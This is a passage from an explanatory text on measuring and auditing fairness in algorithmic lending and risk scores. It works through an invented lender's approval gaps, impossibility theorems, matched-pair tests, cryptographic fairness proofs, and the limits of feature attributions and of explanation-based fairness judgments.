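| False positive rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 40 / 680 = 6% |

A person who would repay has a 50% chance of getting a loan in group B, compared with 80% in group A, although the score predicts repayment equally accurately in both groups. To raise group B's figure to 80%, the lender would have to approve 480 of that group's low scorers at random. Of these, 384 would default, and only 38% of all approved borrowers in group B would repay.

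Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove that a score can meet three fairness conditions at once only if it predicts perfectly or both groups have the same base rate of repayment. The conditions are that the score is calibrated within each group, that people who would repay have the same average score in both groups, and that people who would not repay do too.

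A few lines of algebra show why. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members who would repay, and y the average score of those who would not. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to p, so

p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, which rearranges to p / (1 − p) = y / (1 − x)

If both groups have the same x and y, the right-hand side is the same for both, so p must be too. The one exception is perfect prediction, where x = 1 and y = 0 and the fraction is undefined. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can be approximately satisfied only if p is nearly the same for both groups or prediction is nearly perfect. The result applies to any way of assigning scores, so replacing the software with a loan officer wouldn't avoid it.

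Chouldechova derives a similar conflict for yes-or-no decisions from the equation

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × true positive rate

Here PPV is the share of approved people who repay. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, at least one of the other two rates must differ between them. The dispute over COMPAS, the rearrest score, was largely about which of these rates should be equal across groups.

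She also calculates how unequal error rates can affect people. Suppose a court gives the maximum sentence to everyone above a cut-off score and the minimum to everyone else. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the groups' average sentences then differ by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two sentences. With a 20-percentage-point gap and sentences of one and three years, the difference is almost five months. If a high score led to extra support instead, the group with the higher false positive rate would get more of it.

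The theorem doesn't excuse the first lender for approving 80% of the men who would repay and 53% of the women who would. Both groups have the same base rate, 70%, so the gap isn't mathematically necessary.

### Outcomes that are missing or wrong

A real lender sees repayments only from the people it approved, so the only outcome measure it can calculate directly is the reassuring one, the share of approved people who repaid. The true positive rate also depends on how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. For women, it is 38% if all 610 who were refused would have repaid and 100% if none would have.

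The lender could narrow this range by approving some refused applicants at random. If it approved 100 of the refused women, about 54 would repay and 46 would default, and it could estimate the women's true positive rate at between 49% and 58%. The same experiment with 100 refused men would give a range of about 76% to 85%, with about 65 defaults. A lender might accept these losses, but a court could hardly release defendants at random to improve its estimates. Without an experiment, testers have to assume something about the people refused, for instance that they resemble approved people with similar records, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on that assumption.

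Recorded outcomes can also be biased. Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch half of the reoffenders in the first group and three-quarters in the second. The recorded rearrest rates will be 20% and 30%. A score that reproduced those rates would look well calibrated, but it would rate the second group as 50% riskier only because the police caught more of its reoffenders. No measure that treats rearrest as equivalent to reoffending can detect this. Using health care costs to stand in for medical need creates the same kind of problem.

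### When nobody recorded the protected attribute

Lenders that have to estimate race from surnames and addresses usually apply Bayes' rule. If 20% of people with an applicant's surname belong to a group, the odds are 1 to 4. If members of the group are three times likelier than other people to live in her neighbourhood, the odds become 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. (This assumes that surname and neighbourhood are independent within each group, which is only roughly true.)

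Random mistakes in identifying people's groups make gaps look smaller. Suppose a tester guesses the sex of the lender's 2,000 applicants from their first names and gets 10% of each sex wrong. Each guessed group then includes 100 people of the other sex, so the approval rates appear to be 57.9% for men and 41.1% for women. The gap shrinks from 21 percentage points to 16.8, and the impact ratio rises from 0.65 to 0.71. If the tester knows the error rate, they can recover the true gap by dividing 16.8 by 1 − 2 × 0.10.

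That correction fails when the mistakes are related to the decision. An estimate of people's group based on their addresses works best for those who live in segregated neighbourhoods. If those people are also poorer than the rest of their group, the lender will approve fewer of them, and the estimated gap may be larger than the real one.

### Matched pairs

In a matched-pair test, the tester submits two versions of the same case that differ only in one attribute, such as the applicant's sex, and compares the decisions. Because the tester sets the attribute, the test needs no repayment records and no guesses about real applicants. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this test for language models that decide on loans, job applications and university admissions. In one of their pairs, the two loan applications differed by a single sentence about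 religious affiliation.

Most pairs get the same decision twice and therefore contain no evidence about the direction of a bias. McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs, in which the decisions differ. Say a tester runs 1,000 pairs through a system. In 45 of them it approves only the male version, and in 15 only the female version. If sex made no difference, the discordant pairs should split about evenly, like coin tosses. The test statistic is

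(45 − 15)² / (45 + 15) = 15

A value this large would occur by chance about once in 10,000 tests. The effect size is (45 − 15) / 1,000, or 3 percentage points. A split of 9 pairs to 3 would have the same proportions, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time.

Testing many attributes calls for a stricter threshold. At the usual 5% level, a tester who tried 20 irrelevant attributes would expect one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.25% for each. Arcuschin and colleagues apply it to attributes that a language model proposes after reading a sample of the cases, so their method can find biases that no human thought to look for. They begin with a few hundred pairs, add more in stages, and stop testing an attribute once the evidence is strong or very unlikely to become so, which saves about a third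 of the computing. If a sentence added to indicate an applicant's religion also makes the applicant sound wealthier, the test no longer isolates religion, so they use a second model to screen out such edits.

The invented lender would pass a matched-pair test. Sex is not an input to its formula, so changing "male" to "female" on all 2,000 applications would produce no discordant pairs. The impact ratio would still be 0.65.

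### Causal definitions

The matched-pair test changes the applicant's sex but holds her income constant. One could object that she would probably have earned more as a man. Counterfactual fairness takes this into account. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to the other group and everything that results from membership, such as income, had changed too.

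To apply this definition, the tester needs a causal model of how sex affects income and credit history. Suppose that in the model, being a woman lowers income by 12 thousand dollars, the whole gap between the median earnings given earlier, and has no effect on credit history. The refused applicant would then have had an income of 64 thousand dollars as a man, instead of 52 thousand. That is just enough for a loan, so refusing her was unfair by this definition. If being a woman lowers income by only 6 thousand dollars, she would have scored 47 as a man, and the lender would still have refused her.

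So the verdict depends on a causal assumption that nobody can check from approval records. There is also a moral question about which effects should count. A lender may reasonably say that it needs to know what people earn, however they came to earn it. Some causal definitions allow for this by forbidding sex from affecting the decision along some paths, such as directly, and permitting it along others, such as through income. This helps by making the disagreement explicit, but someone still has to decide which paths are acceptable.

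### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Another test is whether the lender could have done its job as well with a smaller gap. Suppose a different formula approves 520 men and 470 women, and 490 of the men and 441 of the women repay. The lender still makes 990 loans and 931 people still repay them, but the impact ratio rises from 0.65 to 0.90.

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains why there may be a less discriminatory model that is just as accurate as the one a firm uses. Many models can be equally accurate overall while making opposite predictions about particular people, and some of these models will select the groups at more similar rates. In US disparate impact cases, which concern neutral rules with unequal effects, a plaintiff can answer a firm's justification by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that serves the firm's goals equally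 well.

Under the new formula, 70 fewer men who would repay get loans, and 70 more women who would repay get them. A man denied a loan because of the switch could complain that he had done nothing to deserve it. It seems fair to reply that the old formula was no better at identifying people who repay, so he had no special claim to the loan it would have given him.

The simplest way to search is to train many versions of a model with different inputs, settings or random starting points, and compare their gaps. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) calls a search within one type of model "vertical" and proposes adding a "horizontal" search across types, with mortgage lending as its case study. It also describes earlier work showing that, for linear formulas like the invented lender's, an optimiser can find the least discriminatory formula that meets the firm's business constraints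 or establish that none exists.

For more complicated models, a firm could always search longer for a less discriminatory version. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) therefore offers a procedure for establishing that a firm has searched enough. Stopping can be reasonable because each extra model tested tends to help less. Suppose the gaps of retrained models follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best of 100 models will have a gap about 5 points smaller than a typical model's, and the best of 1,000 about 6.5 points smaller, so ten times as much computing reduces the gap by only about 1.5 more points. Part of the best model's advantage will also be luck in the test data, so the firm should measure that model's gap again on fresh applicants.

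### Who can verify the result

Firms do much of this testing themselves because they have the model and the records. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), an interview study, describes lenders' programmes as the longest-running of their kind. But a firm that tests itself can choose the measure, the period and the data, and outsiders have to trust the result.

The two main kinds of independent audit are the black-box audit, in which the auditor sees only the system's decisions, and the white-box audit, in which the auditor also examines the model and its training data. Firms are reluctant to hand these over because they contain trade secrets and personal information. Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024) point out in *OATH* that black-box audits don't reveal where a bias comes from, and that in either kind of audit a dishonest firm might show the auditor one model and use another on its customers.

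Cryptography can be used to check a model that stays secret. The firm first publishes a commitment, a string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. If the firm later swaps in a different model, the string won't match it. The firm then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a statement about the committed model without learning anything else about it.

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) assesses fairness for an individual customer. It computes how far her inputs other than the protected attributes could move before any value of those attributes could change the decision. For each possible combination of protected values, it finds the distance to the nearest point where the decision flips, then reports the smallest of these distances or a cautious underestimate of it. The customer receives a certificate that she can check herself. On a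 German credit data set, a certificate took about 1.17 minutes to generate and occupied 43.5 kilobytes.

By this standard, the invented lender treats the refused woman fairly. She needs 6 more points, and the nearest approved combination of income and history is 6 / √(0.5² + 1²) ≈ 5.4 units away. It would be the same distance away if she were a man. The lender can therefore be certified as individually fair despite an impact ratio of 0.65, for the same reason that it passes the matched-pair test.

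FairProof works only for tiny neural networks because its computing time grows exponentially with their size. In *Certified but Private*, Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) replaced its search with bounds calculated layer by layer, so the time grows much more slowly. They took under six minutes to prove that small changes to an image would not alter the output of a network with 2.9 million parameters. The only network they tested for fairness was a small one from FairProof, with hidden layers of eight and two neurons, and that proof took 35 seconds. These timings exclude the zero-knowledge property, which they expect to increase the time by only a small constant factor.

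Other systems prove statements about groups, which is what the lender's regulator would want. In OATH, the firm proves that the gap between groups is below a public threshold, first on its own test data and later on customers' real applications. Checking every answer would take too long, so the auditor verifies a random sample, whose required size hardly grows with the number of customers. Franzese and colleagues report an average of 9.7 seconds per application for a network with 42.5 million parameters. OATH supports demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds, but it assumes that each application includes the protected attribute, which many lenders would have to estimate, with the errors described above.

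*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) derives a limit on the gap from the model's weights and summary statistics, such as the difference in average income between groups, without running the model on individual cases. With a linear formula and equally long credit histories, a gap of 12 thousand dollars in average income becomes a gap of 6 points in average score, as it did for the two median earners. For neural networks, the calculation gives only an upper limit, which may be well above the real gap, but it is fast, taking 343 seconds for a network with 47 million parameters.

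*ZK-SR117* (2026) comes closest to the lender's case. It describes a proof of the approval gap on 32,768 rows of real US mortgage data from 2022. The data were split into 32 batches. Each batch took under four seconds to prove, and the combined figure was within 0.3 percentage points of the true gap.

A valid proof that a model is fair on one data set does not guarantee that it will be fair to the next applicants. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) conclude that auditors need test data that are independent of the model and its training data, and need to keep collecting fresh data.

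Explanations can also be backed by a proof. Without one, a firm could compute an explanation from a different model, or choose LIME's settings so that a discriminatory decision looks innocent. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) prevents this with a proof that the firm ran LIME correctly on the committed model, with settings it had fixed in advance and sample points that neither side could choose alone. Generating a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it 0.12 seconds. The refused applicant could then be sure that the slopes for income and credit history came from the model that refused her. But the proof does not test whether approval rates differ between groups, so the lender could give every applicant a valid one and still approve 60% of men and 39% of women.

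## What an explanation can and cannot show about fairness

The refused applicant's explanation cites income and credit history, which lenders ordinarily ask about, and does not mention sex. This does not show that the lender treats women fairly. An explanation that did mention sex would not show unfair treatment either, because a model whose explanations always mention sex can have more equal outcomes than one whose explanations never do.

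### A counterexample in each direction

SHAP would give sex a contribution of zero for each of the lender's 2,000 applicants, because the formula has no term for it. Yet the lender approves 60% of men and 39% of women, although the same number in each group would repay. Outcomes can therefore be unfair even when a protected attribute is absent from the explanations.

Fairness does not require that sex be absent from the explanation either. Suppose that the women who apply have on average three fewer years of credit history than the men, mostly because of career breaks, and that the lender offsets this by adding 3 points to every woman's score. Another 130 women get loans, and 100 of them would repay. The approval rate for women rises from 39% to 52%, the impact ratio from 0.65 to 0.87, and the true positive rate for women from 53% to 67%. But sex now appears in everybody's explanation. If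 the inputs are treated as independent, SHAP gives sex +1.5 points for each woman and −1.5 for each man.

This version would fail a matched-pair test, because the lender refuses a man who scores 48 but lends to a woman with the same record, who scores 51. In the United States it would also break the rule against using sex in a credit score. It is crude as well, because a woman who never took a career break gets the points, while a man who spent three years looking after his children does not. Giving points for the career break itself would be better targeted, and sex would again be absent from the explanations. Still, anyone who preferred the original formula because sex never appeared in its explanations would have chosen the formula with the larger gap.

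Deck and colleagues give general reasons why a low importance for a protected attribute does not establish group fairness. Other inputs can carry the same information, as the lender's do. When groups differ on average in the qualities a model measures, a model that ignores group membership will usually select them at different rates, so equalising the rates may require using group membership. The relationship between an input and the outcome can also differ between groups. If students from one group can more often afford training and retakes, the same test score may predict different college results in each group, and a model that uses a student's group as an input can correct for this.

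Some writers define a fair algorithm as one that does not explicitly use protected attributes. On that definition, a faithful explanation of a readable formula settles whether the formula is fair. Deck and colleagues object that the definition assumes group differences come from personal choices and not from injustice. Someone who agrees with them can still care about direct use of protected attributes, since an applicant could reasonably resent losing points for being a woman, whatever happens to women on average. An explanation is better evidence of whether she lost points for that reason than of how approval rates differ between groups.

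### Seven claims about explanations

People expect a good deal more from explanations than this. Deck and colleagues, whose search covered 2016 to September 2022, sorted the claims in their 175 articles into seven types. Each type runs into a different difficulty:

| Claimed benefit of explanation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| It helps achieve fairness in general | The claim leaves open which kind of fairness, and for whom |
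| It lets people report whether a model meets a formal standard | Low importance for a protected attribute does not establish equal outcomes |
| It identifies the sources of unfairness | The analysis needs a definition of fairness, and often strong causal assumptions |
| It helps people reduce unfairness | Removing differences between groups from a model can harm a group for which the inputs predict differently |
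| It informs people's judgments of fairness | Explanations can mislead, even when nobody intends it |
| It makes people see a system as fairer | People should see a system as fair only if it is |
| It lets people apply their own ideas of fairness | LIME and SHAP give poor cues for correcting unequal outcomes |

The review catalogues claims about the benefits of explanations but does not measure how often explanations deliver them. It treats explanation as one tool among many, which may sometimes help people judge whether an input is legitimate to use. Even then, avoiding protected attributes is only part of a fair procedure. The review cites the psychologist Gerald Leventhal, whose requirements also include accuracy and a way to correct mistakes, which calls for something like an appeal process.

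### What an attribution leaves open

A feature attribution can be wrong even about the narrower question of whether a model used sex against one particular person. Suppose another lender's model takes sex as an input. It adds 6 points for women with long credit histories, subtracts 2 points for women with short ones, and does not change men's scores. Half the applicants are women, and half of each sex have short histories. One woman with a short history scores 49, and the lender refuses her. She would have scored 51 and been approved if she were a man, so the lender refused her because of her sex.

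Her SHAP value for sex is exactly zero. Before we know anything about an applicant, the expected adjustment is 1 point. If we first learn that she is a woman, it rises to 2, because women gain 2 points on average. If we first learn that her history is short, it falls to −1, and then to −2 when we learn that she is a woman. Sex therefore adds 1 point in one order and subtracts 1 in the other, which averages to zero.

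Other people's explanations would show that the model uses sex, since a woman with a long history would get +2 for it. A matched pair would also show this, because the lender would approve the refused woman's application if "female" were changed to "male".

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorems cover attribution methods with two properties, both of which SHAP has. The first is that the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the person and its average output. The second is that if the model is a sum of separate terms, one for each input, each input's contribution depends only on its own term. The theorems also assume that the model could be any member of a family, such as neural networks, that is flexible enough for a model to change its behaviour near one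 person and offset the change elsewhere.

The proof depends on being able to offset a change in this way. Suppose equal numbers of applicants have incomes of 48, 52, 56 and 84 thousand dollars, for an average of 60. The invented lender's formula gives them −6, −4, −2 and +12 points for income. A different model might give them −2, −4, −6 and +12. The points average zero in both models, and the refused applicant's income of 52 is worth −4 in both, so she would receive the same attribution from either. But if she earned 4 thousand dollars more, the first model would raise her score by 2 points and the second would lower it by 2.

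Because a rich family of models contains many such pairs, no rule for reading attributions is guaranteed to do better than random guessing at predicting how the output responds to a small change in an input. Bilodeau and colleagues derive similar limits for recommending recourse and for detecting inputs that a model should not rely on. These are worst-case results. Someone who knows that the lender's formula is linear can rule out the second model, and attributions may do much better on the models that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on altered cases, as in a matched-pair test.

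Popoola and Sheppard (2026) go further in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, arguing that explanation methods with access only to inputs and outputs can never certify that a model reasons about different groups in the same way. Their proof sketch relies on the fact that two models can agree on every case an auditor tries and differ on others, which limits matched-pair tests and approval rates just as much. The sketch also fits poorly with their definition, under which a model is fair when people with the same relevant features receive the same distribution of explanations in each group. If two models gave every person identical explanations, both would meet that definition or neither would.

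They are more persuasive about what outcome measures miss. In their example, two loan applicants from different groups have the same record and both get a loan, but the model counts debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favour of the other. Approval rates might not show this difference, even though growing debts would hurt the first applicant's chances more. Comparing the explanations for matched applicants could reveal it.

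All this assumes that whoever supplies the explanation is honest, but Deck and colleagues cite several studies showing that explanations can look fair even when the model is unfair.

### Contesting a single decision

The refused applicant may care less about the system than about getting her own refusal reversed. Freiesleben and colleagues use two standards of correctness to define what would entitle her to a reversal. A decision is normatively correct if it matches the truth, so a lender should approve exactly those who will repay. Since nobody knows this in advance, they also call a decision epistemically correct if it is the one her features warrant. By this standard, the lender should approve her if the true probability of repayment among people with the same features is above its cut-off.

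A lender's decision can differ from what a loan applicant's features warrant because the model estimates her probability of repayment badly or because the lender recorded her features wrongly. She can contest a decision that is epistemically incorrect, meaning that her features don't warrant it, or normatively incorrect, meaning that it is wrong given whether she would repay. Suppose the lender requires a 50% chance of repayment, people with her features repay 40% of the time, and she would have repaid. Refusing her was then epistemically correct but normatively incorrect. Both standards come from the lender's own aims, so she doesn't have to persuade it to adopt a new idea of fairness.

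Freiesleben and colleagues construct a faulty model to show why common explanations fall short. Its single input runs from 0 to 1 and equals the person's true chance of repaying, so a lender with a 50% cut-off should approve everyone above 0.5. The model estimates this chance as twice the input up to 0.5, and as 2 minus twice the input above that. It therefore approves people between 0.25 and 0.75 and refuses everyone else, including the safest borrowers.

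Suppose a model refuses a person with a value of 0.2, and a counterfactual explanation might show that 0.26 would have been enough. Treating such similar people differently seems wrong. The model was correct to refuse the person at 0.2, but it should also refuse people at 0.26.

LIME has the same limitation. For a person at 0.6, it would report that a higher value lowers the estimate, which is the wrong direction. The estimates near 0.6 are very inaccurate, but the model correctly approves everyone there.

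Their example for anchors is a person at 0.55 and the anchor "anyone between 0.25 and 0.75 is approved". This anchor conflicts with the correct rule that people below 0.5 should be refused, which shows that approvals at 0.49, for example, are wrong, while the approval at 0.55 remains correct. But the example depends on the rule not covering the person at 0.55. If a correct rule did cover the applicant, such as "anyone whose savings exceed the loan should be approved", refusing her would be wrong. She could establish this from the rule and the refusal, so the anchor would add little.

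Since most models are wrong somewhere, evidence of a nearby error is weak grounds for reversing a decision. The three kinds of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues accept concern the applicant herself. If 30 of 100 equally good models would approve her and 70 would refuse her, at least 30 must be wrong, whichever answer is correct. A lender that picked one of them at random had at least a 30% chance of deciding her case wrongly. This seems a good reason to review her case but a poor one to give her the loan, since most of the models would refuse her. Even if all 100 models refused her, the refusal could be wrong, because they could share a mistake.

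She has a stronger case if her record contains a wrong value. If the model approves her with the correct income, a lender that trusts its model can't defend the refusal without casting doubt on the model.

The remaining kind is information the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the lender should consider it because, with ideal predictions, using more information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. This is strictly true only for a cut-off of 50%. With other cut-offs, using more information never increases the expected total cost of the mistakes, but it can increase their number. In practice the lender rarely has a model that includes the new information, so the applicant has to argue that it changes her chances enough to change the decision.

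None of this evidence necessarily reveals discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave to other work. If employers underpay women, and lower pay makes some women less able to repay loans, refusing to lend to those women could be correct by both standards and still be part of an injustice.

Huang and Grote are more favourable to explanations when they consider discrimination. They define contestability as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information only has to be compelling enough to trigger a review, which takes less than proving that the decision should be reversed. A counterfactual such as "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough on its own. Such a counterfactual doesn't prove discrimination against the whole group, and equal results across groups wouldn't refute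 it.

It is difficult to get the right counterfactual. One rejected applicant in their paper would have been hired with another year of experience, and would also have been hired if he had been white. The first change might be smaller, and it is more useful to him if he plans to apply again, but only the second gives him grounds for complaint. A model might also reject a woman of colour who would still have been rejected as a white woman or as a man of colour, but hired as a white man. Ruling out discrimination therefore requires testing combinations of attributes too. With two yes-or-no attributes, there are three altered cases to test per applicant, and with five there are 31.

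Sometimes a person needs specialist knowledge to see why a counterfactual matters. Huang and Grote describe a vegan patient to whom a hospital's model assigns a high risk of chronic fatigue, with the explanation that his risk would be lower if he were not vegan. This pattern generally makes sense because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But he has thalassemia, and people with that condition tend to have too much iron, so the pattern probably doesn't apply to him. To help people find arguments like this, Huang and Grote want case workers to help them choose which altered cases to run. The number of queries would have to be limited, since answers can reveal private data or allow someone to copy the model.

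These proposals would not help the refused woman prove that the invented lender treats women unfairly, because it would also have refused her if she had been a man. The version that adds 3 points for women has the smaller gap, but it would give a man with a score of 48 grounds for a complaint, because he would learn that he would have gotten the loan as a woman.

### Tests on models with measurable bias

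Experiments provide some evidence that explanations can help detect bias. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, studied software that detects hate speech, where one form of bias is easy to measure. They replaced words for one group in an online comment with words for another, such as "Muslim" with "Christian", and recorded how much the predicted probability changed. They did this for race, gender and religion with five language models. They trained two older models, BERT and RoBERTa, for the task, and prompted three small chat models, one from the Llama family and two from the Qwen family, without training them. The models had picked up their biases in training, not from any deliberate change by the researchers.

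They then tested whether 16 variants of feature attribution could flag the biased predictions. For each comment, they took the largest attribution on any word that named a group and checked whether it rose with the measured bias. The best variants generally did well across models and types of bias. In one comparison on 4,000 race-related predictions, the researchers flagged the half with the larger attributions. Swapping the group words changed the flagged predictions by an average of 5.02 percentage points and the rest by 0.09.

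Asking a language model to spot the bias was less effective. One of the Qwen models flagged only 86 of its own 4,000 predictions as biased, and these changed less than the rest. A much larger model did better but still missed a lot of bias, because the predictions it did not flag changed by 2.35 points on average.

Attributions can help people find individual predictions that depend on group words. Occlusion, one of the best methods, removes a word and records the change in output. Its success is less surprising because the researchers measured the bias in a similar way. Variants that depended on getting the direction of each word's effect right did considerably worse, and methods that were more faithful to the model were not reliably better at detecting bias.

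Attributions did not reliably identify the fairest model. Wang and colleagues compared standard models with versions that used existing techniques for reducing bias, seven versions of each trained model and four of each chat model. They ranked the versions by average attribution on group words and compared that ranking with the bias measured on new comments. No attribution method consistently did as well as measuring bias directly on a few hundred comments. For the chat models, direct measurement put the versions in exactly the right order. The researchers suspect that training a model to be less biased also changes its attributions, which would make attributions safe to compare within a model but not between models.

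This test concerned swapped words. When Wang and colleagues tried instead to predict gaps in error rates between groups, neither attributions nor direct measurements on the first set of comments did better than chance. A small gap in one sample may therefore be a poor predictor of the gap in the next.

One of their results is a real counterpart to the invented lender. They trained a version of BERT with counterfactual data augmentation, which adds copies of the training examples with the group words swapped. The average change from swapping racial words fell from 3.17 to 0.50 percentage points, so an auditor who checked only for sensitivity to those words in individual comments would have called this an improvement. But the gap between comments about black people and comments about white people in the share of hate speech missed grew from 10.0 to 18.5 points, and the gap in false alarms grew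 from 0.5 to 5.9 points.

Attributions were also useful in training. Penalising a model for relying on group words reduced several gaps between groups, usually with little loss of accuracy. An earlier study had found that this approach could make models less fair. Wang and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty using a measure of fairness as well as accuracy, and they think this is why they did better.

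### Explanations that fit some groups better than others

An explanation can be accurate on average and still be worse for one group. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, trained models to predict high incomes, success in the US bar exam, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They then measured how often simpler explanatory models gave the same answer as the original. When LIME explained a neural network, this rate of agreement differed between groups as follows:

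| Prediction | Groups compared | Average difference in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | Men and women | 20.6 points |
| Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 12.2 points |
| Death in intensive care | Men and women | 1.4 points |
| Reoffending | Two racial groups | 2.4 points |

For logistic regression, a simpler kind of model, the differences were at most 2.4 points. The group with the worst explanations was not always the minority. SHAP had no gaps when it used all the inputs, because it is designed so that its contributions always add up to the model's output. The contributions can add up correctly for everybody and still be divided among the inputs in a way that misleads some people, as happened with the woman with a short history. When the researchers limited SHAP to a few inputs, which makes explanations easier to read, gaps appeared.

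Unequal accuracy matters for judging fairness because it can hide a disparity. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the approval gap in the explanatory model differs from the gap in the real one by exactly the difference between the groups' average errors. Suppose the lender approves 60% of 1,000 men and 39% of 1,000 women, and a simple set of rules matches its decision for 96% of these applicants. The rules wrongly show 20 approved men as refused and 60 refused women as approved. They therefore give approval rates of 58% and 45%, a gap of 13 points instead of 21. The rules understate the men's approval rate by 2 points and overstate the women's by 6, which accounts for the 8-point difference between the two gaps.

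Two remedies helped somewhat. Training LIME's simple models with more weight on the cases they got wrong reduced gaps for three of the four neural networks, but not for the one predicting reoffending. Making the bar exam model itself fairer cut the gap for one type of explanation from 7.4 to 0.8 points. But pushing that model close to equal predicted pass rates for all groups led it to predict that over 99% of students would pass, which would make it nearly useless for admissions.

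It is less clear how much harm these gaps do. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law school admissions officer who sees the explanations, and found that larger gaps led to less accurate decisions for one sex than for the other. They took their assumptions about how people respond to explanations from a study of a different task, and they say that experiments with real users are necessary. Anyone who uses a simple model to explain a complicated one can at least report how closely the two models agree for each group.

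### Explaining a gap after measuring it

Explanations are much more useful once a fairness test has found a gap and somebody wants to know where it comes from. Deck and colleagues describe methods that divide a measured disparity among the inputs. For the invented lender this takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose the women who apply earn on average 4 thousand dollars less than the men, in addition to having 3 fewer years of credit history. Then the gap in average scores is

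0.5 × 4 + 1 × 3 = 2 + 3 = 5 points

Income accounts for 2 of the 5 points and credit history for 3. If SHAP treats the inputs as independent, we get the same answer by averaging the SHAP contributions over all the women and over all the men, then subtracting one set of averages from the other. The baseline cancels out in the subtraction, even though it greatly changed the refused applicant's own explanation.

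The lender also needs to know how these points affect approval rates. If each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 9.4 points, and the cut-off is midway between the two averages, a 5-point gap produces approval rates of about 60% for men and 40% for women, close to the real ones. Closing the gap in credit history alone would raise women's approval rate to about 52%, while closing the income gap alone would raise it to about 48%, so credit history is the better place to start looking.

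The division is less clear when inputs interact or are correlated, because the result then depends on how the method splits combined effects and handles correlations.

Knowing that history accounts for 3 points does not show whether those points are justified. To find out, the lender can check its repayment records to see whether women with 8 years of history repay as reliably as men with the same income and 11 years. If they do, the formula scores women about 3 points too low, and the lender should look for a measure of credit experience that career breaks distort less. If women with 8 years repay only as often as men with 8 years, the formula treats history correctly, and reducing its weight would probably make the predictions worse. After any change to the formula, the lender would have to count approvals and repayments again.

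## Experiments on trust and perceived fairness

An explanation can also change how people feel about a system. Researchers usually study this by showing volunteers a decision with an explanation and asking how much they agree with statements such as "the decision-making process was fair". The answers measure felt trust and perceived fairness, which can rise or fall even when the system stays the same.

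### Early studies of explanation styles

Binns and colleagues ran three studies in the UK using invented cases in which the person always got a bad outcome, such as a refused loan, a missed promotion or a frozen bank account. They wrote explanations in four styles. Input influence explanations were feature attributions, sensitivity explanations were counterfactuals, and case-based explanations described a similar person from a past case. Demographic explanations reported how often people of the same age, sex or occupation got each outcome.

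In the first study, 19 people talked through the cases in a laboratory. Some objected to any use of statistics to judge a person. Another participant thought it was right to refuse a man a loan because the explanation told him what would have got him approved, such as asking for less money.

In the second study, conducted online, each of 325 people saw a dozen cases, with explanations in a single style or with none, and the style made little difference to most of their ratings. In the third study, 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same loan or insurance customer. This time the style mattered, and case-based explanations got lower fairness ratings, especially compared with sensitivity explanations. Like the people in the second study, an applicant who hears from one lender can't compare styles, so rewriting a refusal letter in another style might not change her opinion much.

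Participants who thought the process was fair tended to think the person deserved the outcome (a correlation of 0.69, where 1 would be perfect). Understanding the process was less strongly correlated with thinking the outcome was deserved (0.36). No real model made these decisions, so nobody could say whose fairness ratings were right.

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, used a real model with a known flaw, which they trained on the Broward County data to predict reoffending. One version gave weight to race. For the other, they processed the data first, which removed most of that weight. They asked 160 online participants to judge six predictions each, with explanations in one of the same four styles. Two of the six came from a set of borderline cases in which changing the defendant's race would have changed the first version's prediction.

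On average, participants rated the version that gave weight to race as less fair, and the borderline cases as less fair than the others. Sensitivity explanations exposed the difference between cases better than input influence explanations did. This is not very surprising, because the sensitivity explanation for a borderline case stated that the prediction would have been different for a defendant of another race. That statement is the result of a matched-pair test, so these participants were reading fairness evidence as well as an explanation. Input influence explanations were the same for every defendant, so participants had to work out for themselves whose prediction depended on race.

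The effect also depended on what people already believed. About a third of participants considered using race to predict crime fair or neutral, and they did not rate the first version as less fair than the second.

Case-based explanations again received low ratings, although the difference was only marginally significant. One participant complained that the software had compared a defendant with only 22 identical people, of whom little more than half reoffended. That seems a good reason to doubt the prediction. In 24% of the test cases, between 45% and 55% of identical people had the predicted outcome. Case-based explanations may have been rated low partly because they showed how weak the evidence for these predictions was.

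### Mixed results

Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021) reviewed 39 studies in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* and found no consistent effect of explanations or transparency on perceived fairness. Shin (2021) found that explanations made a news recommendation algorithm seem fairer. A. J. Wang (2018) found that transparency increased perceived fairness, but R. Wang and colleagues (2020) found that the degree of transparency made no significant difference.

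Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), also in the review, found opposite effects in one study of an algorithm that divides resources. Explanations lowered perceived fairness when they helped people see that the division was uneven, and raised it when they helped people see that everyone benefited equally. This is a good result, since people's opinions followed the facts. An average over both situations might have shown no effect.

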